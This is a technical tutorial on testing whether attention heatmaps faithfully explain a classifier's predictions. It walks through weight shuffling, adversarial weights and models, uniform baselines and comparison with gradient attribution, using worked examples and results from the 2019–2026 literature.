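# Testing whether attention weights explain a model's predictions

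## Attention weights and what it means for them to explain a prediction

An attention mechanism is a part of a neural network that combines many vectors into one by taking a weighted average. In a language model, each token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) has a vector, and the attention weights set each vector's share of the average. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Because each token has one weight, the weights are easy to show as a heatmap, such as a film review with dark shading over "waste" and pale shading elsewhere. Researchers and developers often read these heatmaps as showing which words a model relied on for its prediction. Testing whether that is true of a given model requires knowing what the weights are and what "relied on" would mean.

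### Computing attention for one sentence

A classifier reads the text "a dull film" and outputs the probability that the review is positive. Its attention layer scores each token by comparing a vector called the query with the token's key vector. Each token also has a value vector, which carries the content passed on. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. In the transformer's version of attention, a token's score is the dot product of query and key divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each. If d is 4 and the dot products are 0, 4 and 2, dividing by 2 gives scores of 0, 2 and 1. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, here 11.11.

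| Token | Score | e^score | Attention weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| dull | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (−3, 1) |
| film | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 2) |

The layer's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With unrounded weights, this is (−1.66, 1.15). Suppose the classifier's last step uses only the first entry, z, and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The result is 0.16, so the classifier predicts a negative review.

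The weight of 0.67 comes from the query and the key alone. If the value vector of "dull" had been (0, 0), the heatmap would look the same, but the word would have added nothing to the output.

### From one attention layer to many

The models in the 2019 debate over attention as explanation had a single attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly used a bidirectional LSTM as the encoder, the part of the model that turns tokens into vectors before the attention layer. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes text token by token and carries information along. The attention layer took a weighted average of the LSTM's vectors, and one further layer turned the average into a prediction. Their main results use additive attention, which computes the scores with a small neural network instead of a dot product; the softmax and the weighted sum are the same.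 Such a model gives one attention map per text, and everything that reaches the output passes through the weighted sum. But the map shows the weights on encoder vectors, and the vector at "film" also contains information about "dull" because the LSTM has processed both words.

A transformer produces many attention maps. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Every token has its own query, so each head produces a square matrix whose row *i* holds the weights that position *i* gives to all positions. BERT-base, a much-studied transformer encoder, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a text of 20 tokens yields 144 matrices and 57,600 weights. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small generative model, has 28 layers of 24 heads. In generative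 models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

These matrices also leave out much of what a transformer computes. A residual connection adds each attention step's input to its output, so a token's vector reaches later layers even if no head gives it any weight. Feed-forward layers further transform each vector between attention steps.

Mixing between positions adds up over the layers. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured it in BERT on 408 examples from a paraphrase corpus, using gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at each position. After the first layer, the token originally at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector there. This fell to 14.4% by layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. A weight on position 7 in layer 12 is thus a weight on a blend of the whole text.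 Even so, a simple linear mapping recovered the original token from last-layer vectors 93% of the time. It is therefore fair to label a column of the heatmap "dull", as long as readers understand that the column also carries information from other words.

### Four readings of a heatmap

Someone who points to the dark shading over "dull" to explain a prediction may mean any of four things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

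The most modest claim is that this layer, on this text, gave 67% of its weight to the vector at "dull". This is true by construction, provided the software extracted the right numbers. It is also weaker than it sounds, because the weights a head used may not be the only ones that would produce its output. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has at least two more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries, infinitely many other valid sets of weights generally give exactly the same output. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so this applies to texts of 66 tokens or more.

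A stronger reading is that the prediction depended on the word "dull", so a different word there would have changed the output. This claim covers the whole path from input to output, including the encoder below the attention layer and everything above it. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, found that most researchers who study attention as explanation intend this reading, and that they usually assume, without saying so, that the explanation is for a model developer. They concluded that developers should instead use methods that score input words directly, since attention weights reflect only one point in the computation.

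People also use attention maps to draw conclusions about the task, such as that sentiment classifiers rely on adjectives or that certain phrases in hospital notes predict a diagnosis. Such claims cover every model that the same training procedure could have produced, so a single model cannot establish them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can yield contradictory attributions for the same input. Each attribution might be correct for its own model.

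Finally, the map may look right to a person who knows why the review is negative. This can be checked by asking people or by comparing the map with highlights people have made, without examining the model's computation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The two properties at stake here are usually called faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) concluded in *Attention is not not Explanation*, a reply to Jain and Wallace, that whether attention counts as explanation depends on which of these properties one is looking for.

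A map can be plausible to people without being faithful to the model's reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions with the highlights than without them, because a sensible-looking map indicates a correct answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction. Better decisions are therefore not evidence of faithfulness, and neither is users' approval. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether a map matches the model's reasoning, since they would not need the map if they already understood the model.

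Some methods are designed to produce plausible explanations. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network to turn the attention weights of BERT's last layer into highlights like those that human annotators make. On a hate-speech dataset, the network reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.473 against human highlights, while the best of thirteen other methods reached 0.396. The comparison covers only texts that the classifier got right. The result shows that attention patterns contain information about which words people find important, but agreement with annotators cannot show whether BERT used those words.

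An attention map can also be faithful but look wrong to readers. Suppose a sentiment classifier has learned from its training data that reviews naming a certain director are negative, and ignores the adjectives. A map with all its weight on the director's name would be faithful, but most readers would think it was a mistake. This map would be especially useful to someone looking for faults in the model, yet a procedure that rewards agreement with human highlights would give it a low score. Real explanations can show a milder version of this conflict. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compared explanations made of single tokens, token pairs and pairs of longer spans. The span pairs did best on most measures, but they showed a trade-off between one measure of faithfulness and agreement with human annotations.

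### The measures

Gradient attribution scores a token by how the output responds to small changes in that token's input vector. In the example, we use the value vectors as input vectors and, as Jain and Wallace did, hold the attention weights fixed. Raising the first entry of "dull" from −3 to −2.9 raises the probability by about 0.009, which is a gradient of 0.089. The gradients for "film" and "a" are 0.033 and 0.012. All three gradients are the attention weights times the same constant, so the two methods must rank the words alike. This happens because the model has no encoder to mix the words before the attention layer. With an encoder that mixes them, the rankings can differ.

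Leave-one-out removes one token, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. Without "dull", the softmax spreads the weight over the other two words and the probability goes from 0.16 to 0.73, a change of 0.57. Removing "film" changes it by 0.09, and removing "a" by 0.03. A text of *n* tokens takes *n* + 1 runs.

The measured effect of removing a word depends on how it is removed. Bastings and Filippova distinguish leaving a word out from setting its vector to zero. Leaving out "dull" changes the probability by 0.57, while zeroing its vector with the weights held fixed changes it by 0.42. Extrapolating from the gradient, 0.089 per unit over a distance of 3, would predict a change of 0.27. All three numbers are correct answers to how much "dull" mattered. As Madsen and colleagues note, a gradient describes an infinitesimal change, and it approximates removal only where the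 model is close to linear over the whole distance.

The total variation distance (TVD) between two output distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and ranges from 0 to 1. The probabilities of positive and negative are (0.16, 0.84) with "dull" and (0.73, 0.27) without it, so the TVD is ½(0.57 + 0.57) = 0.57. TVD has no sign, so it does not show that removing "film" makes the prediction more negative while removing "dull" makes it more positive.

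For comparing two attention distributions the usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). One first takes the mean *m* of the two distributions *p* and *q*, then computes

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ).

The JSD is 0 when two distributions are identical. It reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when they put all their weight on different tokens. If "dull" and "film" swap their weights in the example, the JSD is only about 0.1, even though the darkest word on the heatmap has changed.

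Rank correlation compares the order of the scores, not their sizes. Suppose attention ranks five tokens A B C D E and the gradient ranks them B A C E D. Kendall's τ is based on how many pairs of tokens the two rankings put in the same order. They disagree on 2 of the 10 pairs (A with B, and D with E), so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's ρ is based on the differences between each token's two ranks, here 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Their squares sum to 4, so ρ = 1 − 6·4/(5·24) = 0.8. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1, with values near 0 for unrelated rankings, but they can differ for the same pair of rankings, so a τ from one paper is not comparable with a ρ from another.

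Kendall's τ also gives the order of the lowest-ranked tokens as much weight as the order of the highest-ranked ones. The film reviews in Jain and Wallace's IMDB dataset average 179 tokens. A review of that length has 15,931 pairs of tokens, and fewer than 6% of them include one of the five highest-ranked tokens. Two methods can therefore agree perfectly on the words a reader would look at and still get a low τ because they rank words like "the" and "of" differently.

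### What to fix before testing

Any test result depends on choices that the person testing should write down first.

A test has to specify which output the attention weights should explain. For a classifier, this may be the probability of the predicted class or the raw score behind it. When the raw score falls from 3 to 2, the probability drops by 0.07, but when it falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability drops by 0.24. Measuring probabilities therefore makes words look unimportant in texts that the model is sure about. The output should also be what the model predicted, whether or not that was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using correct labels in a test of faithfulness, since an explanation has to cover the model's errors too.

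For a transformer, one must also state which layers, heads and matrix rows the map comes from. BERT classifiers make their prediction from a special token at the start of the text, so a common choice is that token's row in the last layer, averaged over the 12 heads. Mihaila kept the heads separate and also used the weights in the opposite direction, from each word to the special token. Attention rollout, which multiplies the matrices of successive layers, is another option. A validator should not try all 144 heads and report the one that scores best on the test data, because with that many candidates some will do well by luck. If a search is necessary, it should be done on separate texts.

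Researchers must also choose whether to score tokens, words or sentences. Transformers often split a rare word into several tokens, and the word's score may be the sum, mean or maximum of its tokens' scores. Summing favors words that split into many tokens and, when sentences are the unit, long sentences.

Researchers disagree about what result would show that attention weights fail to explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace held that if very different weights yield the same prediction, the original weights do not explain it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers one explanation among possible others, so finding a second does not make the first false. A validator who has not chosen between these views beforehand can interpret the same experiment either way. Madsen and colleagues offer a definition that requires validators to specify what counts as failure. An attribution is faithful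 with respect to a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance if its scores predict the effects of those interventions within that tolerance and the model's training covered the kind of inputs they produce. Jacovi and Goldberg would add that the verdict should come in degrees, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. The criterion can be simple. To test whether predictions depended on the highlighted word, for example, a validator might require that deleting the top-ranked word change the predicted probability more than deleting a random word does in at least 80% of 500 unseen reviews.

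## Testing whether the prediction depends on the attention weights

A direct way to test an attention map is to change the weights and see whether the prediction changes. If "dull" has 67% of the weight and the model gives the same answer after that weight moves to another word, the prediction did not depend on how the layer distributed the weight. It may still have depended on the word "dull", because an encoder can copy the word's content into the vectors at other positions. Changing the weights therefore tests the claim that the prediction depends on them. That claim is stronger than saying the layer gave "dull" 67% of the weight, but weaker than saying a different word would have changed the answer.

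The 2019 debate produced four interventions of this kind. A validator should start with retraining, even though shuffling takes less computation, because retraining shows whether a dataset can be used to answer the question.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays fixed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with uniform weights | Every token gets the same weight | Architecture and data | Whether the task needs learned attention |
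| Shuffle the weights | Tokens swap weights at random | The trained model | Whether this prediction depended on which token had which weight |
| Search for adversarial weights | An optimizer picks very different weights for one text | The trained model | Whether this prediction required weights like the original ones |
| Train an adversarial model | A new model learns to predict the same and attend differently | Architecture and data | Whether another model could do the task with a different map |

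None of the four bears on whether a map looks right to people.

### Retraining with uniform weights

The validator trains the model as usual, then trains a second copy in which each of the input's *n* tokens always gets a weight of 1/*n*, and compares the two on test data. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this with an LSTM encoder on six two-way classification tasks. Diabetes and Anemia use hospital discharge summaries, IMDB and SST use film reviews, and the other two use news articles and newsgroup posts, respectively.

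| Task | F1, learned weights | F1, uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On AG News, a model with fixed attention weights does almost as well as one that learns them. The task doesn't need attention, so if changing an AG News model's attention weights doesn't change its predictions, that isn't evidence against attention as explanation in general. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups from their later experiments for this reason and kept SST as a borderline case.

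A small loss after retraining does not show that the original model ignores its attention weights, because the retrained encoder has learned to work with a plain average and the original has not. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, measured the loss with and without retraining. On IMDB, uniform weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 points when the model was trained with them, but by 6.3 points when they replaced the weights of a trained model. The gap can be much larger. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, put uniform weights into trained models. Averaged over five runs, F1 fell by 21.6 points on Anemia and to zero on Diabetes. Someone checking a heatmap from a particular model needs the loss without retraining. The loss after retraining is the relevant measure when choosing a dataset for a study of attention.

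Tasks that compare two texts give very different results. In SNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the model was retrained with uniform weights, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about the level of guessing among three labels. Vashishth and colleagues concluded that attention weights reflect the model's reasoning in such tasks, whereas with a single text they act only as a gate on each token's vector. Their model's design suggests a simpler reason for the drop. The classifier received only a weighted average of the first sentence's vectors, so the second sentence could affect the answer only through the weights. With uniform weights, it could not affect the answer at all. The drop shows that the model needs weights that vary with the second sentence, but it doesn't show that the most heavily weighted word decided the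 label.

### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace ran the encoder once, kept its vectors, and reassigned the attention weights to randomly chosen tokens. They repeated this 100 times for each text, computed the total variation distance (TVD) between the new and the original prediction each time, and took the median.

The three attention weights in the review "a dull film" can be ordered in only six ways. The probability of a positive review is 0.16 when "dull" keeps its weight of 0.67, 0.51 when it gets 0.24 and 0.65 when it gets 0.09. The median TVD is about 0.35, so this prediction depends on which word has which weight. Suppose instead that an LSTM below the attention layer has encoded the negative sentiment in all three vectors, so that the first entry of each is −1.66. The heatmap could look the same, but the probability would stay at 0.16 however the weights were shuffled.

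In most of their datasets, Jain and Wallace found many texts where one token had a large weight and shuffling the weights still barely changed the output. The main exception was the Diabetes task, where shuffling caused large changes when the model had predicted that the patient was diabetic. They suggested that a few words in the notes are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, so the prediction changes sharply when those words lose their weight.

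Tutek and Šnajder explained why shuffling the attention weights often has little effect. In these models, the raw score behind the prediction is the weighted average of the scores each token's vector would get on its own. If almost every vector points to the same answer, any set of weights will produce that answer. They calculated the probability each vector alone would give the predicted class, where 0.5 means the vector favors neither class, and averaged the results. The average was 0.89 on AG News, where shuffling lowered F1 by 3.9 points, and 0.57 on Anemia, where it lowered F1 by 22.4 points.

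They then trained models with a penalty that kept each token's vector close to the word's own embedding. On SST, F1 fell only from 84.2 to 83.5, but the drop caused by shuffling grew from 5.0 to 18.0 points. Adding LSTM layers had the opposite effect. On IMDB, the drop was 13.4 points with one layer and 1.4 with three. Robustness to shuffling thus depends largely on how far the encoder has spread information between positions. This robustness is a good reason to distrust the word labels under a heatmap, but it does not show that the highlighted word had no influence. A validator can compute the single-vector scores before shuffling, and if they nearly all agree, shuffling will make little difference.

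Shuffling the weights also has little effect on the prediction when the weights are already nearly equal. Jain and Wallace therefore plotted the median change in the prediction against the largest weight in each text, which is better than reporting one average for a dataset.

Some researchers remove weights instead of shuffling them. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a model for forecasting irregular time series, set the weights of the three most attended variables to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and compared the squared errors with those of the intact model on the same targets. Removing the top three made the forecasts substantially worse, which the paper presents as evidence that the weights are faithful. It also ran the test on the three least attended variables. This comparison is easy to pass, because removing most of the weight in an average nearly always changes the average more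 than removing a small part of it. Three randomly chosen variables would be a more informative control, as would a set of variables that together held as much weight as the top three.

### Searching for adversarial weights

Random shuffles may miss weights that are very different from the original and still give the same prediction. Jain and Wallace searched for such weights directly. For each text, with original weights α and prediction ŷ, they looked for *k* alternative sets of weights α⁽¹⁾, …, α⁽ᵏ⁾ that

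maximize Σ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + 1/(k(k − 1)) · Σ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾), the second sum running over pairs i < j,

subject to TVD(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, ŷ) ≤ ε for every i.

The first sum pushes the alternatives away from the original weights, and the second pushes them away from each other. The tolerance ε was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers. The search used a standard gradient-based optimizer, with a penalty for exceeding the tolerance instead of a hard limit. The result for each text is the largest JSD among the alternatives that stayed within the tolerance.

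Their best-known example is a film review that includes the words "what a waste of time". The original map puts most of its weight on "waste", and the model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The search found weights that highlight "was" instead and leave the prediction at 0.01. Across the datasets, many texts had alternative weights with a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69, often even when one token originally had most of the weight. Positive Diabetes cases were again the exception, with low JSDs.

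In "a dull film", the search would not find very different attention weights. Keeping the probability within 0.01 of the original requires the weight on "dull" to stay between about 0.65 and 0.68, and the highest possible JSD is about 0.13. The search succeeds on real reviews because they have many more tokens and because an LSTM produces several vectors that would each give much the same prediction alone.

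The tolerance is also easier to meet when the prediction is confident. For a review predicted at 0.01, any raw score below about −3.9 passes. For a review predicted at 0.5, the raw score has to stay within 0.04 of its original value. A validator can avoid this by setting the tolerance on the raw score, or can at least report results separately for confident and uncertain predictions.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

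In the first published version of their paper, Jain and Wallace concluded that the original weights do not uniquely explain the prediction. In the revised version, they added that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter made three objections.

They argued first that the model computes attention weights with parameters it learned together with everything else, and that Jain and Wallace changed the weights independently of those parameters. The experiment doesn't show that the model could have produced the weights on "was". Jain and Wallace acknowledged that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention module. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) included a similar requirement in its definition, under which weights fail to be identifiable only if the attention module could produce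 different weights with the same output.

Their second objection was that Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights separately for each text. In a long review, the search can adjust well over a hundred weights and has to preserve only one number, the model's prediction. Finding such weights for thousands of separate texts does not show that one model could produce different attention weights on all of them and still predict well.

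Last, they objected that an explanation does not have to be the only one. Jain and Wallace accepted that several plausible explanations might exist, but argued that the model should then highlight all of them.

The objection about detached weights is weaker against the claim that *this* prediction depended on *these* weights. An intervention can be informative even if it creates a state that the model would not reach by itself. If the output stays the same, it did not depend on what changed. The objection is stronger against treating the adversarial map as a rival explanation, because there is no reason to think that any model works that way.

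Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends largely on what someone wants to know. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) describes a review that is favorable because of several passages, any one of which would be enough. An attention map that highlights one of them gives a true reason for the prediction, but it would mislead a developer who expects the prediction to change when that passage is removed.

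The argument that the two maps contradict each other is weaker for "waste" and "was", though, because the LSTM's vector at "was" can contain information from "waste". Weight on either position may therefore draw on the same word.

Naim and Asher tried to restore uniqueness by removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the layer's output. They treated the weights as a vector and subtracted its component in every direction that changes neither the weighted sum of the value vectors nor the weights' sum of 1. Two sets of weights that give the same layer output then become identical. In tests on Wiegreffe and Pinter's models, the predictions stayed almost the same after this step, and Naim and Asher reported that the original and adversarial weights became nearly identical.

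The mathematics does not guarantee that last result. An adversary only has to match the final prediction, which it can do with a different layer output, and then the cleaned weights will differ too. In the paper's appendix, a weighted distance between the cleaned original and adversarial weights is 0.15 on AG News but 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups, where the adversary also imitated the predictions less well. The cleaned weights can also be negative, so they are not always a probability distribution, contrary to what Naim and Asher claim. For example, if three tokens have weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and one-entry value vectors of 1, −1 and 0, the procedure changes the weights to 0.82, −0.15 and 0.33, which give the same output. A validator who uses the method should check for negative weights before drawing a heatmap.

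### Training an adversarial model

To meet their own objections, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new model to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. For each text, the loss is

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷᵦ) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ αᵦ),

where *a* is the adversary and *b* the base model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an asymmetric measure of difference between distributions from which the JSD is built. The setting λ controls how much difference in attention is worth relative to matching predictions. The adversary has to produce its weights with a working attention module and one set of parameters for all texts.

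Such models exist. On SST, an adversary reached an F1 of 0.823, compared with 0.831 for the base model, while its attention had an average JSD of 0.514 from the base model's. On IMDB the adversary's F1 was 0.906 at a JSD of 0.405, on Anemia 0.942 at 0.481, and on Diabetes 0.775 at 0.409. These are the best scores among adversaries with a JSD above 0.4, so they somewhat overstate how well such adversaries typically perform.

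Wiegreffe and Pinter varied λ and plotted the loss in agreement (TVD) against the difference in attention (JSD). The later a curve rises, the easier attention is to manipulate. They conceded that most of the curves support the claim that manipulation is easy. On IMDB, the TVD was 0.011 with no pressure on attention, and it rose only to 0.014 at a JSD of 0.405 and 0.038 at 0.691, almost the maximum. But the curves lie well above the results of the text-by-text attack, so the weights can vary less freely than that attack suggested. Attention was harder to manipulate on Diabetes, where F1 fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646 and the curve for positive cases rose early.

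A trained adversary provides little evidence about why the base model made a particular prediction, because the adversary has a different encoder and may have learned to use other words. It is more relevant to claims about the task, which a single model's attention map cannot establish. The difference in attention between the adversary and the base model needs a baseline, which Wiegreffe and Pinter supplied by retraining the base model with other random seeds.

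Tutek and Šnajder had two further reservations about the method. First, an adversary trained on the base model's predictions instead of the true labels will copy the base model's mistakes, which may lead it to the same patterns in the data and so to similar attention. Second, we can't tell from a high JSD alone whether the adversary has found another sensible set of words or a meaningless one. They also cite research showing that developers can train models to display misleading attention maps without losing much accuracy.

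The trained adversary may not work on every task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that it failed to produce different attention weights when extended to question answering and inference between sentences. This fits the large losses from uniform weights on such tasks, although one failed search does not prove that no adversary exists.

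### Using the weights to guide a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether adversarial weights are as good as the originals. They replaced the LSTM with a small network that processes each token without seeing its neighbors. They then trained this network with the attention weights for each text fixed in advance and measured its F1. If the weights are concentrated on informative words, the network should do well.

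| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, and they helped more than the weights that the simple network learned for itself. On SST and IMDB, the adversarial weights were worse than uniform ones, presumably because they took weight away from the words that carry sentiment. On Anemia alone, the adversarial weights matched the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that the adversary's attention had moved less on Anemia than on the other tasks, and that a few telltale words in the Anemia notes are hard to replace.

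This is good evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary, but it concerns which words are informative for the task rather than which words the LSTM used. A hand-compiled list of sentiment words could also guide the simple network well without explaining anything about the LSTM. The LSTM also reads the whole text before setting the weights, so it could in principle encode its answer in them, for example by highlighting commas in negative reviews and full stops in positive ones. The simple network would learn this code and score well, but the heatmap would be useless to a reader. A validator should therefore look at the highlighted words as well as the F1.

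### Reducing the adversary to one score

Training an adversary for many values of λ is laborious and produces a curve instead of a number. Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, proposed AtteFa, which needs only one adversarial training run. They divided the TVD and the JSD by their maximum values, so that both run from 0 to 1, and trained the adversary to minimize the scaled TVD minus the scaled JSD. The score is

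AtteFa = min(scaled TVD / scaled JSD, 1).

A score near 0 means the adversary's attention was very different, with almost no loss of agreement. Averaged over nine seeds, LSTM models scored 0.01 on AG News, 0.04 on Diabetes, 0.08 on IMDB and 0.12 on Anemia. Models with a context-free encoder scored between 0.19 and 0.38 on the same four tasks.

Amini and Kosseim also made artificial reviews from the filler word "something" and a known number of sentiment words. The context-free model scored 0.82 when each review had one sentiment word and close to 0 when three quarters of the words carried sentiment. The drop makes sense, since attention can shift freely among many equally informative words.

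The LSTM's AtteFa of 0.03 on the artificial reviews with one sentiment word is harder to accept. Only that word could reveal the answer, and the LSTM classified the reviews with an F1 of 0.974, so its correct predictions must have depended on the word. The adversary's LSTM could move the word's information to another position and attend there. AtteFa can therefore be low even when the attention map points to the right word, so it should not serve as a test of whether a prediction depended on that word.

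The score also assumes a fixed trade-off between agreement with the base model and divergence in attention. With the context-free encoder on IMDB, the adversary's F1 fell to 0.158 because it maximized the JSD instead of imitating the base model. Finally, Amini and Kosseim defined AtteFa only for two-way classification with a single attention head. With several heads, an adversary could obtain a high JSD just by swapping the heads' roles.

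### The same interventions on transformers

Shuffling has larger effects on transformers than on the LSTM classifiers. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled BERT's attention weights cumulatively, layer by layer, and performance fell substantially even on single-text classification. In a translation transformer, performance fell most when they shuffled the attention weights in the first decoder layer or those that link the decoder to the source text, where shuffling nearly stops information from reaching the translation. These drops show that transformers depend on their attention weights as a whole, but not that any one of BERT's 144 heatmaps explains a prediction.

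Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, adapted the uniform baseline. For each head, they averaged the attention matrices over many texts and used the average for every input. They left the rest of the pretrained model unchanged and trained a new classifier on top. Across six tasks and two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, replacing every matrix lowered performance by an average of 8%. Replacing only the half that seemed least important to the model lowered performance little or not at all.

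The average hides large differences between tasks. With constant matrices, the smaller RoBERTa model kept its score of 0.93 at labeling parts of speech, but fell from 0.47 to 0.31 at judging whether sentences are grammatical. The constant matrices still mix information between positions. The score for recognizing names fell from 0.92 to 0.89 with these matrices, but to 0.55 when each token could attend only to itself. Hassid and colleagues therefore tested whether attention has to adapt to the text, rather than whether attention matters at all. The stronger models lost more, so the 8% may understate the loss in models better than these.

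The replacement of individual heads is the most useful part of this experiment for someone reading a heatmap. If a constant matrix can replace a head's attention weights without hurting the model's performance, that head's map looks much the same for any text, so its shading can't explain why the model gave a particular text its label. Most of the averaged matrices had such a pattern, with each token attending mainly to itself or its neighbors.

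An intervention on a transformer can also fail to take effect as intended, and an unchanged output would then not show whether the prediction depends on the attention weights. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* confirmed that its intervention had moved 16–24% of the attention in generative models before examining whether their behavior changed in the predicted direction.

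## Comparing attention with gradient attribution

To test whether the words under an attention heatmap are the right labels, researchers compare the heatmap with scores computed for the input words themselves, since changing the attention weights doesn't test this. They usually compute the scores with gradient attribution, which in its simplest forms needs only one forward and one backward pass per text. The comparison gives evidence about whether the prediction depended on a given word, but it is only as reliable as the gradient scores, and researchers disagree about whether those should be the standard.

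### The procedure

For each test text, the validator:

1. chooses the output to explain, such as the raw score of the predicted class;
2. computes the gradient of that output with respect to each token's input vector;
3. reduces each gradient vector to a single number;
4. ranks the tokens by that number and, separately, by attention weight, using the same set of tokens in both rankings;
5. computes a rank correlation between the two rankings, usually Kendall's τ.

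The result is one correlation per text. Correlating within each text is important because attention weights sum to 1 across a text's tokens, so the average weight is 0.05 in a sentence of 20 tokens and 0.0005 in a hospital note of 2,000. Gradients also tend to be smaller in long texts, so pooling the tokens of all texts would produce a correlation that partly reflects text length.

The validator should report the spread of the correlations as well as their mean. In one of Jain and Wallace's tasks, telling hockey posts from baseball posts in 20 Newsgroups, the mean τ for one class was 0.07 and the standard deviation was 0.17. If the distribution was roughly bell-shaped, the correlation was negative in about a third of that class's texts. A reader who saw only the mean might conclude that attention and gradients were nearly unrelated in every text.

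A classifier's attention weights are the same whichever class the validator asks about, but its gradients generally differ by class. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), which presents an attribution method for transformer classifiers, compared the token rankings each method gave for different classes. The average rank correlation (τ) was near 1 for raw attention and below 0.05 for several methods that use gradients. An attention map therefore can't explain why a model chose one class over another, and the validator should compare it with gradients for the class the model predicted.

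With two classes and one raw score, a plain gradient ranking of the tokens is the same whether the output is the raw score or the probability *p*. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the raw score multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), a factor that is the same for every token. With three or more classes, the two outputs can produce different rankings.

### Three gradient scores

Let *y* be the chosen output, xₜ the input vector of token *t*, and gₜ = ∂y/∂xₜ the gradient, which has as many entries as xₜ. Three common methods turn gₜ into a score.

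A plain gradient score uses only gₜ. The validator can take the L2 norm of gₜ, which is its length √(Σ gₜᵢ²), or the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Some researchers take the mean of the entries instead, but then positive and negative entries cancel. For example, a gradient of (0.3, −0.3) has a mean of 0 and an L2 norm of 0.42.

Gradient times input is the dot product xₜ · gₜ. It depends on both the token's vector and how sensitive the output is to that vector.

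Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline input *b* that is meant to contain no information. It averages the gradient along the straight line from *b* to *x*:

IGₜ = (xₜ − bₜ) · ∫₀¹ gₜ(b + u(x − b)) du.

Software replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen to a few thousand points. The scores of all tokens then add up to y(x) − y(b), a property called completeness. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that gradient times input is the one-step version of integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers who study the inner workings of language models rediscovered gradient times input under the name "attribution patching".

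The table gives all three scores for the review "a dull film", where the probability of a positive review is 0.16. As before, the input vectors are the value vectors, and the attention weights are fixed. The baseline is a vector of zeros.

| Token | Attention weight | Gradient (L2 norm) | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.09 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| dull | 0.67 | 0.089 | −0.268 | −0.409 |
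| film | 0.24 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.050 |

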